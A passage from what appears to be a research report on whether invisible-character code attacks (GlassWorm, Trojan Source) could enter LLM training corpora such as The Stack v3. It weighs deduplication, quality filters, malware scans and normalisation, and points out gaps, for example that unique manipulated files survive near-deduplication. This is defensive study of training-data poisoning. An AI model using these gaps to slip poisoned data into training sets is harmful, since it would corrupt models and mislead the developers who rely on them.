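Decoding a valid UTF-8 file preserves every character and its position, including zero-width spaces, Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones, and bidirectional controls. Hugging Face does not list Unicode normalisation or the removal of invisible characters among its processing steps. Files in other encodings are less predictable, because some characters would change if the detection program misidentified the encoding.

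All the steps that Hugging Face describes are automatic. At one second per file, a person would need almost 500 years to look at all 15.6 billion files. Many projects require a second programmer to approve each change, so some of the code had human review before it reached the corpus, but Hugging Face doesn't require this. It warns users that the dataset may contain malicious code.

### Which incidents came before the crawl

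The files that GitHub found in its 2021 scan, and the test programs that Boucher and Anderson published that year, were old enough for the crawler to collect. Any that were still on a default branch at the time of the crawl could have entered The Stack v3, subject to the rules on forks, format and licences.

GlassWorm came later. Aikido (2026) dates its discovery of the attackers' move to GitHub repositories to 31 October 2025, twelve weeks after the crawl ended. The Stack v3 therefore can't contain the infected files from that wave or from the larger one in March 2026. The malicious packages of March 2025 predate the crawl, but they were on npm, which Hugging Face didn't crawl. Their code could be in the corpus only if someone had also put it on GitHub.

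The Stack v3 may contain a clean version of a project from before GlassWorm infected it. Hugging Face records the commit it downloaded from each repository, so anyone comparing the corpus with a list of infected repositories has to check the commit as well as the repository name.

A corpus's contents can be many months older than its release. Hugging Face released The Stack v3 in July 2026, almost a year after the crawl. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v3, documented on Hugging Face, came out in May 2026 and adds 146 million GitHub files to two earlier NVIDIA collections. Its cut-off is 30 September 2025, so it also misses both waves. A team that crawled GitHub in the second week of March 2026 could have picked up infected files from repositories that their owners or GitHub hadn't yet cleaned or deleted.

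### Files that someone later repairs or deletes

The Stack v3 includes the text of each file, so if a programmer removes hidden characters from a file after the crawl, the corpus still has the old version. Developers can ask Hugging Face to remove their code, and it does so before the next patch release, but fixing a file on GitHub doesn't trigger a removal. A new release also doesn't change the copies that other teams have already downloaded.

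NVIDIA instead publishes each file's repository, path and commit, but not the text, so users have to fetch the file themselves. The commit still identifies the old version even if the project has since repaired the file. If the owner has deleted the repository, new users can't get the file from GitHub, although anyone who fetched it earlier may still have a copy.

Old files can also pass from one corpus to another. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, NVIDIA and JetBrains are among the companies that trained models on earlier versions of The Stack. Qin and colleagues in turn took about 220 billion tokens of real source code from NVIDIA's first collection, and they mention no ten-star rule for that collection.

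The best measurement of outdated files comes from Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*. They studied two training versions of The Stack v2, one with about 583 million files and a more heavily cleaned one with 87 million. To find out whether any project had ever replaced a file with a newer version, they looked up a fingerprint of each file's exact contents in World of Code, a research archive with the histories of nearly all public open-source projects.

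In a random sample, 17.3% of the files in the larger version had a newer revision somewhere, which corresponds to about 101 million files overall. In the smaller version, the share was 10.2%. Jahanshahi and Mockus then searched the programmers' descriptions of those later changes for words such as "fix" and "bug". By this measure, about one in six of the outdated files in the larger version had received a bug fix, and about one in seven in the smaller. The method is rough, since three of the 20 changes they checked by hand were not clearly bug fixes.

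They also searched all of the smaller version for files whose later changes mentioned a CVE number. They found 19,944 such files, or about one in 4,400, which between them were linked to 6,947 different vulnerabilities. The true number of vulnerable files could be higher, because many programmers fix a security problem without citing its CVE number, or it could be lower, because a change that fixes one file often touches others that were never vulnerable.

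Many of these files were already outdated when The Stack v2 was released in 2024, since the median date of the changes that replaced them was June 2020. When a project fixes a bug in a file, the copies in other projects usually don't change. A crawler can therefore download the newest version of a repository and still get an old, faulty file. The same would apply to a manipulated file copied before its original owner cleaned it up.

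Copying also makes files hard to trace. In the larger version of The Stack v2, 15.5% of files appeared in more than one project, and for about two thirds of those, the project named in the dataset was not the one where the file first appeared. The Stack v3 should make tracing easier, since Hugging Face lists every crawled repository that contains an identical copy of a file.

Jahanshahi and Mockus didn't look for invisible characters, and their method would miss many manipulated files because it depends on someone having noticed a problem and fixed it. About 58% of the files in the larger version had never changed since their creation. The researchers suspect that hardly anyone used these files, though they didn't test this. If one of them contained hidden text that nobody had found, it would have no newer version, so the method would miss it.

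### Snapshot and history corpora

Suppose someone hides text in a file in March and a maintainer removes it in May. A snapshot from April contains only the manipulated version, and one from June contains only the repaired version. Whether a snapshot corpus captures the manipulation therefore depends largely on the crawl date, especially if the attack lasts only a week.

A corpus collected in June that includes repository history can contain all three versions, because deleting text from the current version of a file leaves it in the history unless the owner rewrites that history.

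*Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) divides history corpora into two kinds. A full-file history corpus treats each version of a file as a separate document. An edit corpus is used to train a model on changes, so in this example it would include the edit that added the hidden text and the one that removed it. CommitPack, for instance, contains the text before and after each of 57.7 million commits. StarCoder's developers used 64 GB of commits to train their open code model, mostly on a changed passage with up to 32 lines around it.

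Developers are making more use of commit history because it shows how programmers change code, but it also adds a large amount of old text. Chopra, of the code-hosting company GitLab, measured 306 randomly chosen repositories and found that a typical full history held the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. In 25 large, long-running projects, the typical figure was 89. These are upper limits, since every published history corpus uses only part of the history. The random sample also excluded projects with fewer than 200 commits or fewer than ten stars, which probably have less repetition.

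Most of the repetition comes from small edits to large files. In a typical repository, only 8.7% of the text in a changed file is new. An added line therefore reappears in every later version of the file until someone removes it. Chopra followed 2,229 real bug fixes from SWE-bench, a test of AI coding ability, and found that the added lines appeared in a median of 18 later versions of the files.

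Hidden text would carry over in the same way until someone noticed it. The figure of 18 doesn't directly apply, though, because it comes from a bug fix, which maintainers want to keep. If they found and removed a manipulation within days, it might be in only one or two versions.

### What closed laboratories disclose

All of this evidence comes from publicly documented corpora. Qin and colleagues put GPT, Claude and Gemini in the least transparent group of models. They add that even companies that release model weights, such as the developers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, withhold most details of their training data.

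Recent laws have produced only general descriptions of training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data in 12 categories. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic posted documents in response, but neither identified the specific datasets it had used. The European Union also requires a public summary. *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press, assesses these summaries and finds that open-source developers are the most transparent.

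Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), written for the EU, reports that the training data for Claude Opus 5 includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it software code. The sources include Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and "specialized datasets available through platforms like GitHub and HuggingFace". Anthropic also collected material, including open-source software, with its own web crawler, ClaudeBot. The training data also includes some users' coding sessions, with their permission.

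The summary doesn't name a code corpus or any repositories. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it used snapshots or histories, when it collected the code, or whether it removes or converts unusual characters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 adds little, mentioning deduplication and classification as cleaning methods without giving rules for either.

ClaudeBot collected data for Claude Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026, a period that includes both waves of GlassWorm attacks on GitHub, so it could have collected infected files. But Anthropic doesn't disclose whether ClaudeBot downloaded source files from GitHub during those weeks, or whether any infected file was used in training.

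## Does deduplication remove manipulated files?

Deduplication can reduce many copies of a manipulated file to one, but it isn't designed to remove a file that resembles no other. The software measures how much text the files share, not whether that text is harmful or fully visible to a person.

The corpus builders cited below explain how their software treats files in general but don't report testing it on manipulated files. The claims below about manipulated files are therefore inferences from the published rules.

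### Identical copies

Exact deduplication finds files that are identical byte for byte. The software runs each file through a hash function to get a short fingerprint. Identical files always get the same fingerprint and different files almost never do, so the software can keep one file per fingerprint without comparing the files themselves.

Copying is so common on GitHub that this step greatly shrinks a corpus. The repositories that Hugging Face downloaded for The Stack v1 held 51.76 billion files but only 5.28 billion distinct ones, so about nine in ten were exact copies. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face computes the fingerprint from the decoded text.

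If a manipulated file had spread unchanged to 500 repositories, this step would keep one copy. It wouldn't match the manipulated file to its clean original, though, because adding a single zero-width space changes the fingerprint.

### How near-deduplication works

Most code pipelines use MinHash to find files that are nearly the same. The software splits each file into words, counting numbers and variable names as words. It then lists every run of, say, five consecutive words. These runs overlap, so the phrase "return the sum of both numbers" contains two, "return the sum of both" and "the sum of both numbers".

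The Jaccard similarity, J, of two files is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two files combined. It is 1 for files with the same set of sequences and 0 for files with none in common.

Two ordinary versions of a file, from before and after a bug fix, might each contain 110 different sequences, 100 of which occur in both. Each version then has 10 sequences that the other lacks, which makes 120 distinct sequences in all, so J is 100/120, or about 0.83. If a corpus's builders set the threshold at 0.7, the two versions count as near-duplicates.

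Computing J this way for every pair isn't practical, since a billion files form about 500 quadrillion pairs. MinHash replaces each file's list of sequences with a short signature. A hash function gives each sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence, and the software records the smallest number for each file. For the two versions above, the smallest numbers match if the lowest of all 120 belongs to one of the 100 shared sequences. Each of the 120 sequences is equally likely to have the lowest number, so the chance of a match is 100/120, which equals J. *DafnyBench* (2024) states the general rule in its appendix.

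One match or mismatch is weak evidence, so the software repeats the procedure with many hash functions. With 256 of them, the two versions should agree on about 213 numbers. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes the same method for a collection of Somali web pages, gives the standard error of the estimate as √(J(1 − J)/k), where k is the number of hash functions. In this example the standard error is about 0.023, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.81 and 0.86.

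Even short signatures are too numerous to compare pair by pair. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids this by cutting each signature into bands and comparing only files that agree on every number in at least one band. With b bands of r numbers each, two files with similarity J have a 1 − (1 − J^r)^b chance of being compared. *SomaliWeb v1* used 16 bands of four numbers, so a pair with a similarity of 0.83 is almost certain to be compared, but a pair with a similarity of 0.2 has only about a 2.5% chance. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) used 9,000 numbers per document, which takes much more computing power.

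Many pipelines then check the candidates and discard false matches. As the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out, this check can't recover pairs the search missed, so some near-duplicates may stay in the corpus.

Finally, the software joins matching pairs into groups. If file A matches B and B matches C, all three usually end up in one group, even if A and C are not similar enough to match directly. The simplest version of the method keeps one file from each group and removes the rest.

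### The settings of The Stack

All three versions of The Stack use signatures of 256 numbers but differ in other ways. For v1, the table gives the settings of the first release, because Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* mentions a stronger strategy in a later release but doesn't give its details. The sizes come from Hugging Face's comparison of the three versions.

| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
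| Words per sequence | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Size before near-deduplication | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Size afterwards | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Reduction | 55% | 52% | 13% |

v1 used sequences of one word, so it compared only the vocabulary of two files, not word order. SantaCoder's developers, who were building an early code model, changed the settings to five-word sequences and a threshold of 0.7, and v2 kept those settings. Chopra reports that the change removed a further 16 to 20% of files.

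No threshold is obviously correct. *SantaCoder* (2023) mentions good duplicates with a similarity as low as 0.65, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a threshold of 0.95 for training data. The two versions in the example above have a similarity of 0.83, so they are near-duplicates by v3's standard but wouldn't be at 0.95.

The 13% in the table stands out, partly because of a bug that made v2 discard more files than intended. Hugging Face discovered the bug while building v3. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* also describes a change in method. v2 accepted the matches proposed by locality-sensitive hashing, while v3 checks each one against the estimated similarity. But v3 also compares files across all programming languages, while v2 compared them only within each language, and the wider comparison should, if anything, find more duplicates. The totals may also count identical copies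 differently, so the comparison is rough.

The 13% means that near-deduplication accounts for fairly little of the removal of manipulated files in v3. Most of the reduction between the full and training versions comes from later steps.

### Which copy stays

When v3's software finds a group of near-duplicates, it keeps the file from the repository with the most stars. It breaks ties by preferring the repository with more forks, then a file with a permissive licence over one with no licence, and finally the oldest repository. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a similar order for v2 in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, with stars and forks first and the latest commit date as a tiebreaker. They wanted to preserve the context of whole repositories. None of these criteria depends on the text of the file.

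A manipulated file and its clean original often share most of their text, so near-deduplication may group them even though exact deduplication doesn't. The ranking then determines which one stays in the training data. If a repository with three stars contains a copy of a popular library with hidden text in one file, v3 would keep the clean original of that file because the original repository has more stars. But if the popular library itself is manipulated, v3 would keep the manipulated file and drop clean copies from less popular projects. GlassWorm shows that this second case is plausible, although its attacks on GitHub came after v3's crawl.

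The order of the steps also matters, because v3 chooses between near-duplicates before it applies the quality filters. If the file it keeps then fails a filter, the corpus presumably ends up with no file from that group of near-duplicates. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UltraData-Code*, clean their files before deduplicating them, so a file that fails their filters can't displace one that would have passed.

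### Files that have copies and files that don't

Keeping one file per group is common but not universal. For The Stack v1, Hugging Face required only that every file in an original group resemble at least one file it kept, so several files from a large group could remain. Tu and colleagues keep half of each group, rounded up. From a group of 100 copies of a manipulated file, their rule would keep 50, while v3's would keep one. Whether the difference matters depends on how many poisoned documents it takes to change a model.

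Tu and colleagues also state that a file with no near-duplicates is kept. The same follows from v3's rule, because a file that is alone in its group is automatically the one to keep. A manipulated file that someone wrote from scratch for one repository would therefore survive deduplication unchanged, as would any other original file.

Such unique files may be a small part of a corpus. In Tu and colleagues' collection, near-deduplication cut the number of Python files from about 1.05 billion to 575 million. Their rule never removes more than half of a group of near-duplicates, so at least 91% of the Python files must have had a near-duplicate, and at most about 96 million had none. The files with near-duplicates probably include exact copies, because Tu and colleagues describe no separate step for removing those. For Rust, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 59% with a near-duplicate,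 so the share of unique files can be much larger in less common languages.

All of these methods compare whole files. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists this as one of the limits of deduplication and gives the example of a short question inside a much longer document. Chopra found that in a typical repository, even after near-deduplication, 4.5% of the source text was in passages of at least 128 bytes that also appeared in another file in the same repository. Removing these would take a tool that searches for repeated passages.

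This probably applies to GlassWorm. The 151 repositories that Makari found shared a short piece of decoding code, but the projects around it were different, so near-deduplication would not group their files because of that code alone.

In the full version of The Stack v3, Hugging Face labels each near-duplicate with the number of its group. A researcher who knows of one manipulated file in the corpus could use this number to look up similar files and check them for the same hidden text.

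### Many versions of the same file

Near-duplicates in a snapshot corpus come mostly from people copying files between projects, while most of those in a history corpus are successive versions of the same file. Chopra tested how the usual tools would handle them.

The random sample contained 306 repositories, up to 40 for each of eight programming languages, drawn from a list of 122,189 with permissive licences. Chopra took every distinct text version of every file in each repository, then ran the deduplication script released by BigCode, the collaboration behind The Stack v1 and v2. The script used sequences of five words and a threshold of 0.7, as in v2. Chopra also ran it on ten of the 25 large projects.

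Exact deduplication removed almost nothing, because each edit produces a file with a new fingerprint. Near-deduplication removed most of the repetition. In a typical repository from the random sample, it reduced the history from 19 copies' worth of the current code to about two. The large projects also ended up with about two, even though their histories are much longer. The remaining versions are mainly those on either side of a big rewrite, which share too little text to count as near-duplicates. With a stricter near-duplicate threshold of 0.9, about four copies' worth remained in the random sample and almost six in the large projects.

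The script kept the current version of only 52% of files in the random sample and 40% in the large projects. For the rest, it kept an older version or a similar file from elsewhere in the repository. These shares aren't a fixed property of near-deduplication, because the script keeps whichever member of a group it reads first, and Chopra had sorted the versions by fingerprint, which is effectively a random order in time. When Chopra applied a rule that keeps the newest member of each group, the share rose to 94% in both sets, and the rule added only 0.1 to 0.2 copies' worth of text.

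Chopra didn't look at manipulated files, but the same selection rule would apply to them. A typical source file in the random sample has seven versions. Suppose the script put all seven in one group and kept one without regard to date. If only one version contained hidden text because a maintainer soon removed it, that version would have a one in seven chance of being kept. If the hidden text had gone unnoticed through six versions, the chance of keeping a manipulated version would be six in seven.

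Keeping the newest version would help if the maintainer had removed the hidden text before the history was collected, because the corpus would then normally contain the repaired file. If nobody had noticed the hidden text, the newest version would still contain it, and this rule would reliably select a manipulated file.

Chopra makes a similar argument about the bug fixes in SWE-bench, which developers want to keep out of training data. Near-deduplication keeps at least one version from each group, and that version may contain the fix. Chopra therefore recommends a separate search through every version that enters the corpus. Chopra also inferred this from the deduplication rule and didn't trace individual fixes through the groups. The case for a separate search seems at least as strong for hidden text, which may be in only one version of a file.

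History corpora may not go through near-deduplication. Chopra knows of no published one whose builders ran it across the versions of a file. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that its developers near-deduplicated their source files but skipped this step for their commit data because they ran out of time. Chopra advises against near-deduplicating edit corpora because the model is supposed to learn the differences between versions.

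## Do quality filters and malware scans look for them?

None of the filters described for StarCoder2 and The Stack v3 checks for invisible characters or bidirectional controls. The filters measure things like line length and the share of letters in a file, to remove data files, machine-generated code and other poor training material. StarCoder2's developers also ran an antivirus scan, which removed about one file in 11,000. Hugging Face lists no such scan for The Stack v3.

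Quality filters and sampling still remove a lot of text, which may include some manipulated files. But removing a file because the corpus already has too much Java doesn't detect the manipulation.

### What the quality filters measure

Lozhkov and colleagues list the filters they used to turn The Stack v2 into training data for StarCoder2. Hugging Face said in a reply to a user that near-deduplication came before the other filters. Hugging Face uses the same filters for v3, with small changes to the lists of languages they apply to.

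| Filter | What it measures | Which files the StarCoder2 developers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Share of alphabetic characters | Less than 25% |
| Line length | Average line and longest line | Average above 100 characters, or any line above 1,000 |
| File length | Number of lines | More than 100,000, or more than 512 for plain text and some data formats |
| Encoded data | Long stretches of data written out as text | One stretch above 1,024 characters, or more than half the file in total |
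| Generated code | Phrases such as "automatically generated" | A phrase of this kind in the first five lines |
| Web pages | Text that a visitor to the page would read | HTML with less than 100 characters of it, or where it makes up less than 20% of the file |

Two low-level languages are exceptions, in which digits count along with letters. HTML, JSON, Markdown and several other formats often have long lines, so the only limit for them is 100,000 characters in the longest line. The developers also used go-enry, a program that identifies programming languages, to recognise generated files that contain none of the usual phrases.

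Two of these filters are less relevant to invisible characters than their descriptions suggest. The encoded-data filter's rule for "Unicode strings" matches escape sequences, which are visible, and measures how much of a file they make up. The web page filter measures "visible text", Lozhkov and colleagues' term for the words on a page as opposed to the markup around them.

The rule closest to a character check applies only to pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The developers dropped files from these that had non-English text in Markdown, the format of most READMEs. This rule filters by language, so it might exclude a README in Persian whether or not it contains hidden text.

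A file with personal data normally stays in the dataset. A model called StarPII finds the personal details, and the software replaces them with placeholders, though Hugging Face warns that the model misses some. In v3, Hugging Face redacts only the training version this way and leaves redaction of the full version to its users. It labels files in the full version that seem to be generated or copied from a third party, and notes that the "generated" label may be unreliable. It has no label for unusual characters.

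Fifteen volunteers inspected some of the data for The Stack v2 to judge whether each file type as a whole was worth keeping. They reviewed about 1,000 file extensions and excluded 130.

### The malware scan of The Stack v2

The only security step in preparing StarCoder2's training data was a scan with the antivirus program ClamAV. Lozhkov and colleagues used version 1.2 and added third-party signatures from SaneSecurity as of 16 November 2023, except those SaneSecurity considered likely to flag harmless files. The scan covered source code, pull requests, notebooks and GitHub issues, but not the documentation, Wikipedia articles or Stack Overflow questions also used for training. It removed 59,442 files, or 0.009% of 654 million.

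A signature describes something an analyst has already found in a malicious file. Cisco, whose security researchers maintain ClamAV's signatures, lists several types. One is a fingerprint of a whole file, which matches only exact copies, much like those in exact deduplication. Another is a fragment of the file's contents. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* explains that analysts write the fragment as hexadecimal numbers and can add wildcards, which match any byte or any number of bytes. A fragment with wildcards can match several versions of the same malicious program.

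This kind of search matches bytes, so it works on invisible characters too. If an analyst found a malicious file with invisible characters and made a signature from a fragment that included them, ClamAV could find the same fragment in other files. But someone has to find the first example. ClamAV asks users to submit malicious files that its latest signatures miss for analysts to review.

Signature matching therefore helps detect malware that people have copied between repositories for years, but it gives much less assurance about attacks that nobody has reported yet. The earliest known GlassWorm packages date from March 2025, sixteen months after the signatures that Lozhkov and colleagues used. This gap did not affect The Stack v2, whose files date from 2023 or earlier, but it shows why a corpus needs signatures at least as recent as its files.

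ClamAV can also remove old signatures. Its collection had been growing since 2002 and had become expensive to distribute, so ClamAV announced that it would retire signatures that no longer provided value. Scanning The Stack v2 again today might give a different count from the same files.

Lozhkov and colleagues also published the signatures that matched most often. The top one, which seems from its name to detect malicious Visual Basic scripts, matched 11,876 files. Two of the top ten have "Spam" in their names. The matched files were most often plain text (13,281), HTML (11,336) and JavaScript (10,210). Much of this looks like the ordinary malware and junk that antivirus programs were designed to catch.

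Lozhkov and colleagues don't report how many flagged files contained invisible characters, so we can't tell how many manipulated files the scan removed. The 0.009% figure also isn't an estimate of how much of the corpus was malicious. It leaves out malware without a signature and may include harmless files, since the paper calls the flagged files only "potentially malicious".

Hugging Face doesn't mention a malware scan among the processing steps for v3. It says that licence detection, quality filters, the replacement of personal data and the grouping of files by repository follow v2's methods. It also warns about malicious code in the dataset and adds that people could use models trained on the dataset to produce malware. Hugging Face probably didn't repeat the scan, though it doesn't say so. It says the release includes the code used to build the dataset, which would be a better source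 than the documentation for checking this.

### Most removals have nothing to do with security

The steps after near-deduplication cut The Stack v3 by 84%, from 99.3 to 15.9 terabytes. None of the steps that Hugging Face lists for this reduction was a security check.

Besides the quality filters, Hugging Face used a blocklist of file types it didn't consider code. It capped XML, HTML, JSON and JavaScript at a fixed size each because there was so much of them. It also dropped part of any repository larger than 1.5 gigabytes to stay within the file format's limits. The documentation doesn't break the 84% down by step.

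Lozhkov and colleagues give more detailed figures for The Stack v2, comparing the deduplicated corpus with the final training data for 32 popular languages. The amount of text fell by 70%, but the number of files fell by only a third, from 784 million to 528 million. HTML accounted for about half of the lost text. The table shows how much the results varied by language.

| Language | Files after near-deduplication (millions) | Files in the training data (millions) | Share kept |
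|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 56.93 | 56.19 | 99% |
| Rust | 2.22 | 2.19 | 99% |
| C | 20.78 | 19.18 | 92% |
| JavaScript | 108.87 | 66.91 | 61% |
| Java | 154.28 | 62.27 | 40% |
| HTML | 90.23 | 5.23 | 6% |

After near-deduplication, the corpus held 548 gigabytes of Java, and about 480 were left when the developers came to balance the languages. They then cut Java by about 60%, to 200 gigabytes, to bring it closer in size to the other languages, not because the removed files were bad. If the corpus still contained a manipulated Java file at that point, the cut may well have removed it along with many good files.

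These are averages for all files. Lozhkov and colleagues didn't measure the rates for manipulated files, so the averages don't show that cleaning removed 84% of the manipulated files in v3 or kept 99% of the manipulated Python files in v2.

The reason a file was removed also matters. If a malware scan flags a file with hidden code in it, the developers know that this malware is in their data, and the same signature will find other files with the same fragment, including in later corpora. If the file disappears because the developers cut Java to 200 gigabytes, they learn nothing about the malware, and a second copy in another repository might stay. The model isn't trained on the file in either case, but only the scan is a safeguard that would work again.

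These pipelines list no test for hidden characters, so a file that stays in the corpus hasn't passed one. It has only passed other filters, such as those for normal line lengths and enough letters, and the developers didn't happen to leave it out when they balanced the languages.

Someone who knew of a manipulated file could look for it in both the full and training versions of The Stack v3. If it was only in the full version, they could check which of the documented rules applied to it, although the sampling steps might make it unclear why the file was left out.

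### What newer pipelines judge

Some developers have moved away from hand-written rules. *Seed-Coder* (2025), from ByteDance, argues that such rules are subjective, sometimes conflict and take a lot of work to maintain across many programming languages. It mentions another project that used more than 130 of them.

ByteDance began with deduplication and a syntax check, which discarded files that a parser (a program that analyses the grammar of code) couldn't read without errors. Together these steps cut the raw data by about 98%. ByteDance then had a language model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, rate 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. It trained a much smaller model on those ratings, scored the remaining files with it, and dropped the lowest-scoring files, about 10%.

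A model can detect problems that are hard to write a rule for. *Seed-Coder* gives the example of a short Python function that prints a description of the temperature. The function has detailed comments and a tidy structure, but it prints "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, an impossible condition that a limit on line length would not catch.

The scoring model might notice something odd about a manipulated file, depending on whether the hidden characters reach it in a form it can recognise. But hidden characters aren't among ByteDance's four criteria, and the developers don't report testing for them.

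Some evidence suggests that model scores depend heavily on presentation. When ByteDance scored web pages with a similar method, online shops and documentation sites got higher scores because their formatting was consistent. Forums got lower scores even when their content was valuable, and the developers had to correct for this. This evidence comes from web pages, but it is a reason not to treat a high quality score as a sign that a file is safe.

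Tu and colleagues kept many of the old rules in UltraData-Code. Their first round of screening uses the same 25% minimum for letters as StarCoder2 and similar limits on encoded data. They describe its purpose as judging "textual usability rather than compilation or semantic correctness". One check removes bytes that aren't valid UTF-8, or rejects the whole file if they make up more than a quarter of it. This check targets damaged text and doesn't catch invisible characters, because they are valid UTF-8.

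For the next cleaning step, Tu and colleagues assigned 160 file extensions to nine sets of rules. The rules for many source files set a minimum share of programming keywords and a maximum share of digits. Assembly files need enough processor instructions, and web style sheets need the right structure. Text and documentation files get only a filter for garbled text.

All nine sets also include common handling of encoding, whitespace, line endings and garbled text. Of the steps described here, this one seems the most likely to affect invisible characters, even if that wasn't its purpose. Tu and colleagues don't list the characters it covers, so it could remove some invisible characters or none.

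This cleaning reduced the collection from about 7.8 billion files to 7.1 billion. Roughly a fifth of the removed files, about 137 million, were dropped because they contained phrases that mark generated code. For a smaller, more selective dataset, Tu and colleagues also trained models to pick out files with useful algorithms. They added a quality score based on ByteDance's instructions, and 92% of the Python files met its threshold.

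Infosys, an IT services company, went further and ran some of the code. Its *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes Mify-Coder, a small model trained largely on The Stack v2. The developers considered more than 50 signs of quality and chose measures such as the ratio of comments to code. They also used models that rate how readable and educational a file is. Finally, they parsed the code and ran "selective execution checks" to remove files that were malformed or wouldn't run.

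Infosys checked whether the code was valid and behaved plausibly, not whether it did what a reader would expect. The Trojan Source test programs also compiled and ran. Infosys doesn't explain how it selected files to run or what it counted as plausible behaviour.

Mify-Coder may have benefited indirectly from the ClamAV scan, but its paper doesn't specify which version of The Stack v2 Infosys started with. The version that the StarCoder2 developers prepared for training excluded the files they had removed as malware, but an earlier version might still have contained them.

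*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), from the online retailer JD.com, describes a mixture of rules and model scores. The rules measure the proportions of letters, digits and whitespace, among other things, and look for "suspicious patterns". The examples given of these patterns are generated and encoded content, rather than security threats. The developers also trained a classifier to find prohibited material, but they describe it as part of their web-page pipeline and don't mention it for code.

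JD.com's developers also found that some of their rules removed too much, so they let the later scoring stage decide whether to keep files that broke those rules. If other developers do the same, crude rules will remove fewer files, and any manipulated files that those rules used to remove by accident would reach the scoring stage instead.

### What published descriptions leave out

Some developers may scan their training data for malware or unusual characters, including hidden ones, without telling anyone. They may have good reasons not to publish the details of a security check.

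Even a detailed description of a cleaning process can leave out steps. A programmer might add a line to a script that deletes zero-width characters and think it too minor to mention in a paper. Outsiders can check for this in an open corpus like The Stack v3 by searching the files, but with a closed corpus they have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

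## Do the characters reach the model, and can it read them?

If a manipulated file stays in a corpus, its invisible characters will probably reach the model. Unicode normalisation leaves nearly all of them alone, and most tokenisers turn them into tokens like any other character. Models can also learn to reproduce invisible characters, at least when researchers fine-tune them on many marked documents. Following a message written in these characters is harder, and the models in a 2026 test rarely did so without help.

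### What normalisation changes

Unicode can often store the same text in more than one way. The letter Ç, for example, can be one code point or two, a C followed by a cedilla. Normalisation converts both to the same form so that a program comparing them finds a match. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes canonical and compatibility versions of normalisation.

Canonical normalisation unifies characters and sequences that should always look and behave the same, such as the two ways to encode Ç. Compatibility normalisation also replaces variants of ordinary characters, such as superscript digits, with the ordinary ones. Neither changes text that is entirely ASCII, so both leave most source code unchanged.

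| Kind of character | Canonical | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| Accented letter stored in two ways | Converted to one form | Converted to one form |
| Ohm sign, a duplicate of the Greek omega | Becomes omega | Becomes omega |
| Full-width letters, superscripts, joined "fi" | No change | Become ordinary letters and digits |
| No-break space | No change | Becomes an ordinary space |
| Cyrillic "o" that looks like a Latin "o" | No change | No change |
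| Zero-width spaces and joiners, variation selectors, bidirectional controls | No change | No change |

In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well normalisation removes lookalikes. They were studying watermarks, hidden signals that someone adds to a finished text by swapping in homoglyphs or inserting invisible characters. In 40 language varieties, canonical normalisation removed almost nothing. Compatibility normalisation removed 96% of the variants it is meant to replace, and missed some because the researchers' Python software used older Unicode tables. It kept 93% of the homoglyphs from other scripts.

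So neither procedure would remove the bidirectional controls in a Trojan Source file, the variation selectors that Koi found in GlassWorm, or the Cyrillic letter in Boucher and Anderson's homoglyph test. A developer would need a separate step to delete or replace them.

It's hard to tell how many code pipelines normalise their text, because published descriptions such as those of The Stack v3 and UltraData-Code don't cover it. Even a complete description of the cleaning might not be enough, because some tokenisers also normalise text. For most of the characters that matter here, though, normalisation makes no difference.

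The Unicode Consortium warns against applying the compatibility version blindly, because it can erase distinctions that matter. *Character Model for the World Wide Web*, a guide from W3C, the main web standards body, gives the example of "8½", which turns into "81/2". In source code, a change like that inside a string could alter the program's behavior.

### When a language model rewrites the code

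Some developers have a language model rewrite code before they train on it, for example to tidy it. This can change a file much more than normalisation does, because the model writes the whole file again. An invisible character survives only if the model includes it in the new version.

In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) placed marks made of invisible characters in 2,000 prose documents, then checked how many they could still detect after altering the text. All the marks survived random typos, and 99.9% survived when software replaced half the words with synonyms. None survived when a language model paraphrased the text, or when software translated it into French or Russian and back into English.

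Some invisible characters may remain even when no marks are detectable, since losing part of a mark is enough to make it undetectable. Results for prose also might not apply to code. A paraphrase is supposed to change the wording, but someone rewriting a program normally has to keep the contents of its strings, which is where GlassWorm's attackers hid their code.

Language models can copy invisible characters. Li and colleagues asked three chatbots to repeat text containing each of 130 such characters. DeepSeek reproduced all 130. Le Chat did too when the text was in the message, but it wrote visible escape sequences when the text was in an attached file. ChatGPT reproduced only 32 from the message and 33 from a file. The researchers used the public websites, so a filter on ChatGPT's site could explain the low number. They also asked for exact repetition, whereas a developer might want a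 model to tidy the code.

Even if rewriting removes the invisible characters, it may keep the flaw they hid. Suppose a manipulated function skips a security check, and invisible characters hide this from reviewers. If a model rewrites the function faithfully, the new version could lack the characters but still skip the check. The training data would then contain a security flaw with no sign that someone had hidden it on purpose.

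### How a tokeniser handles rare characters

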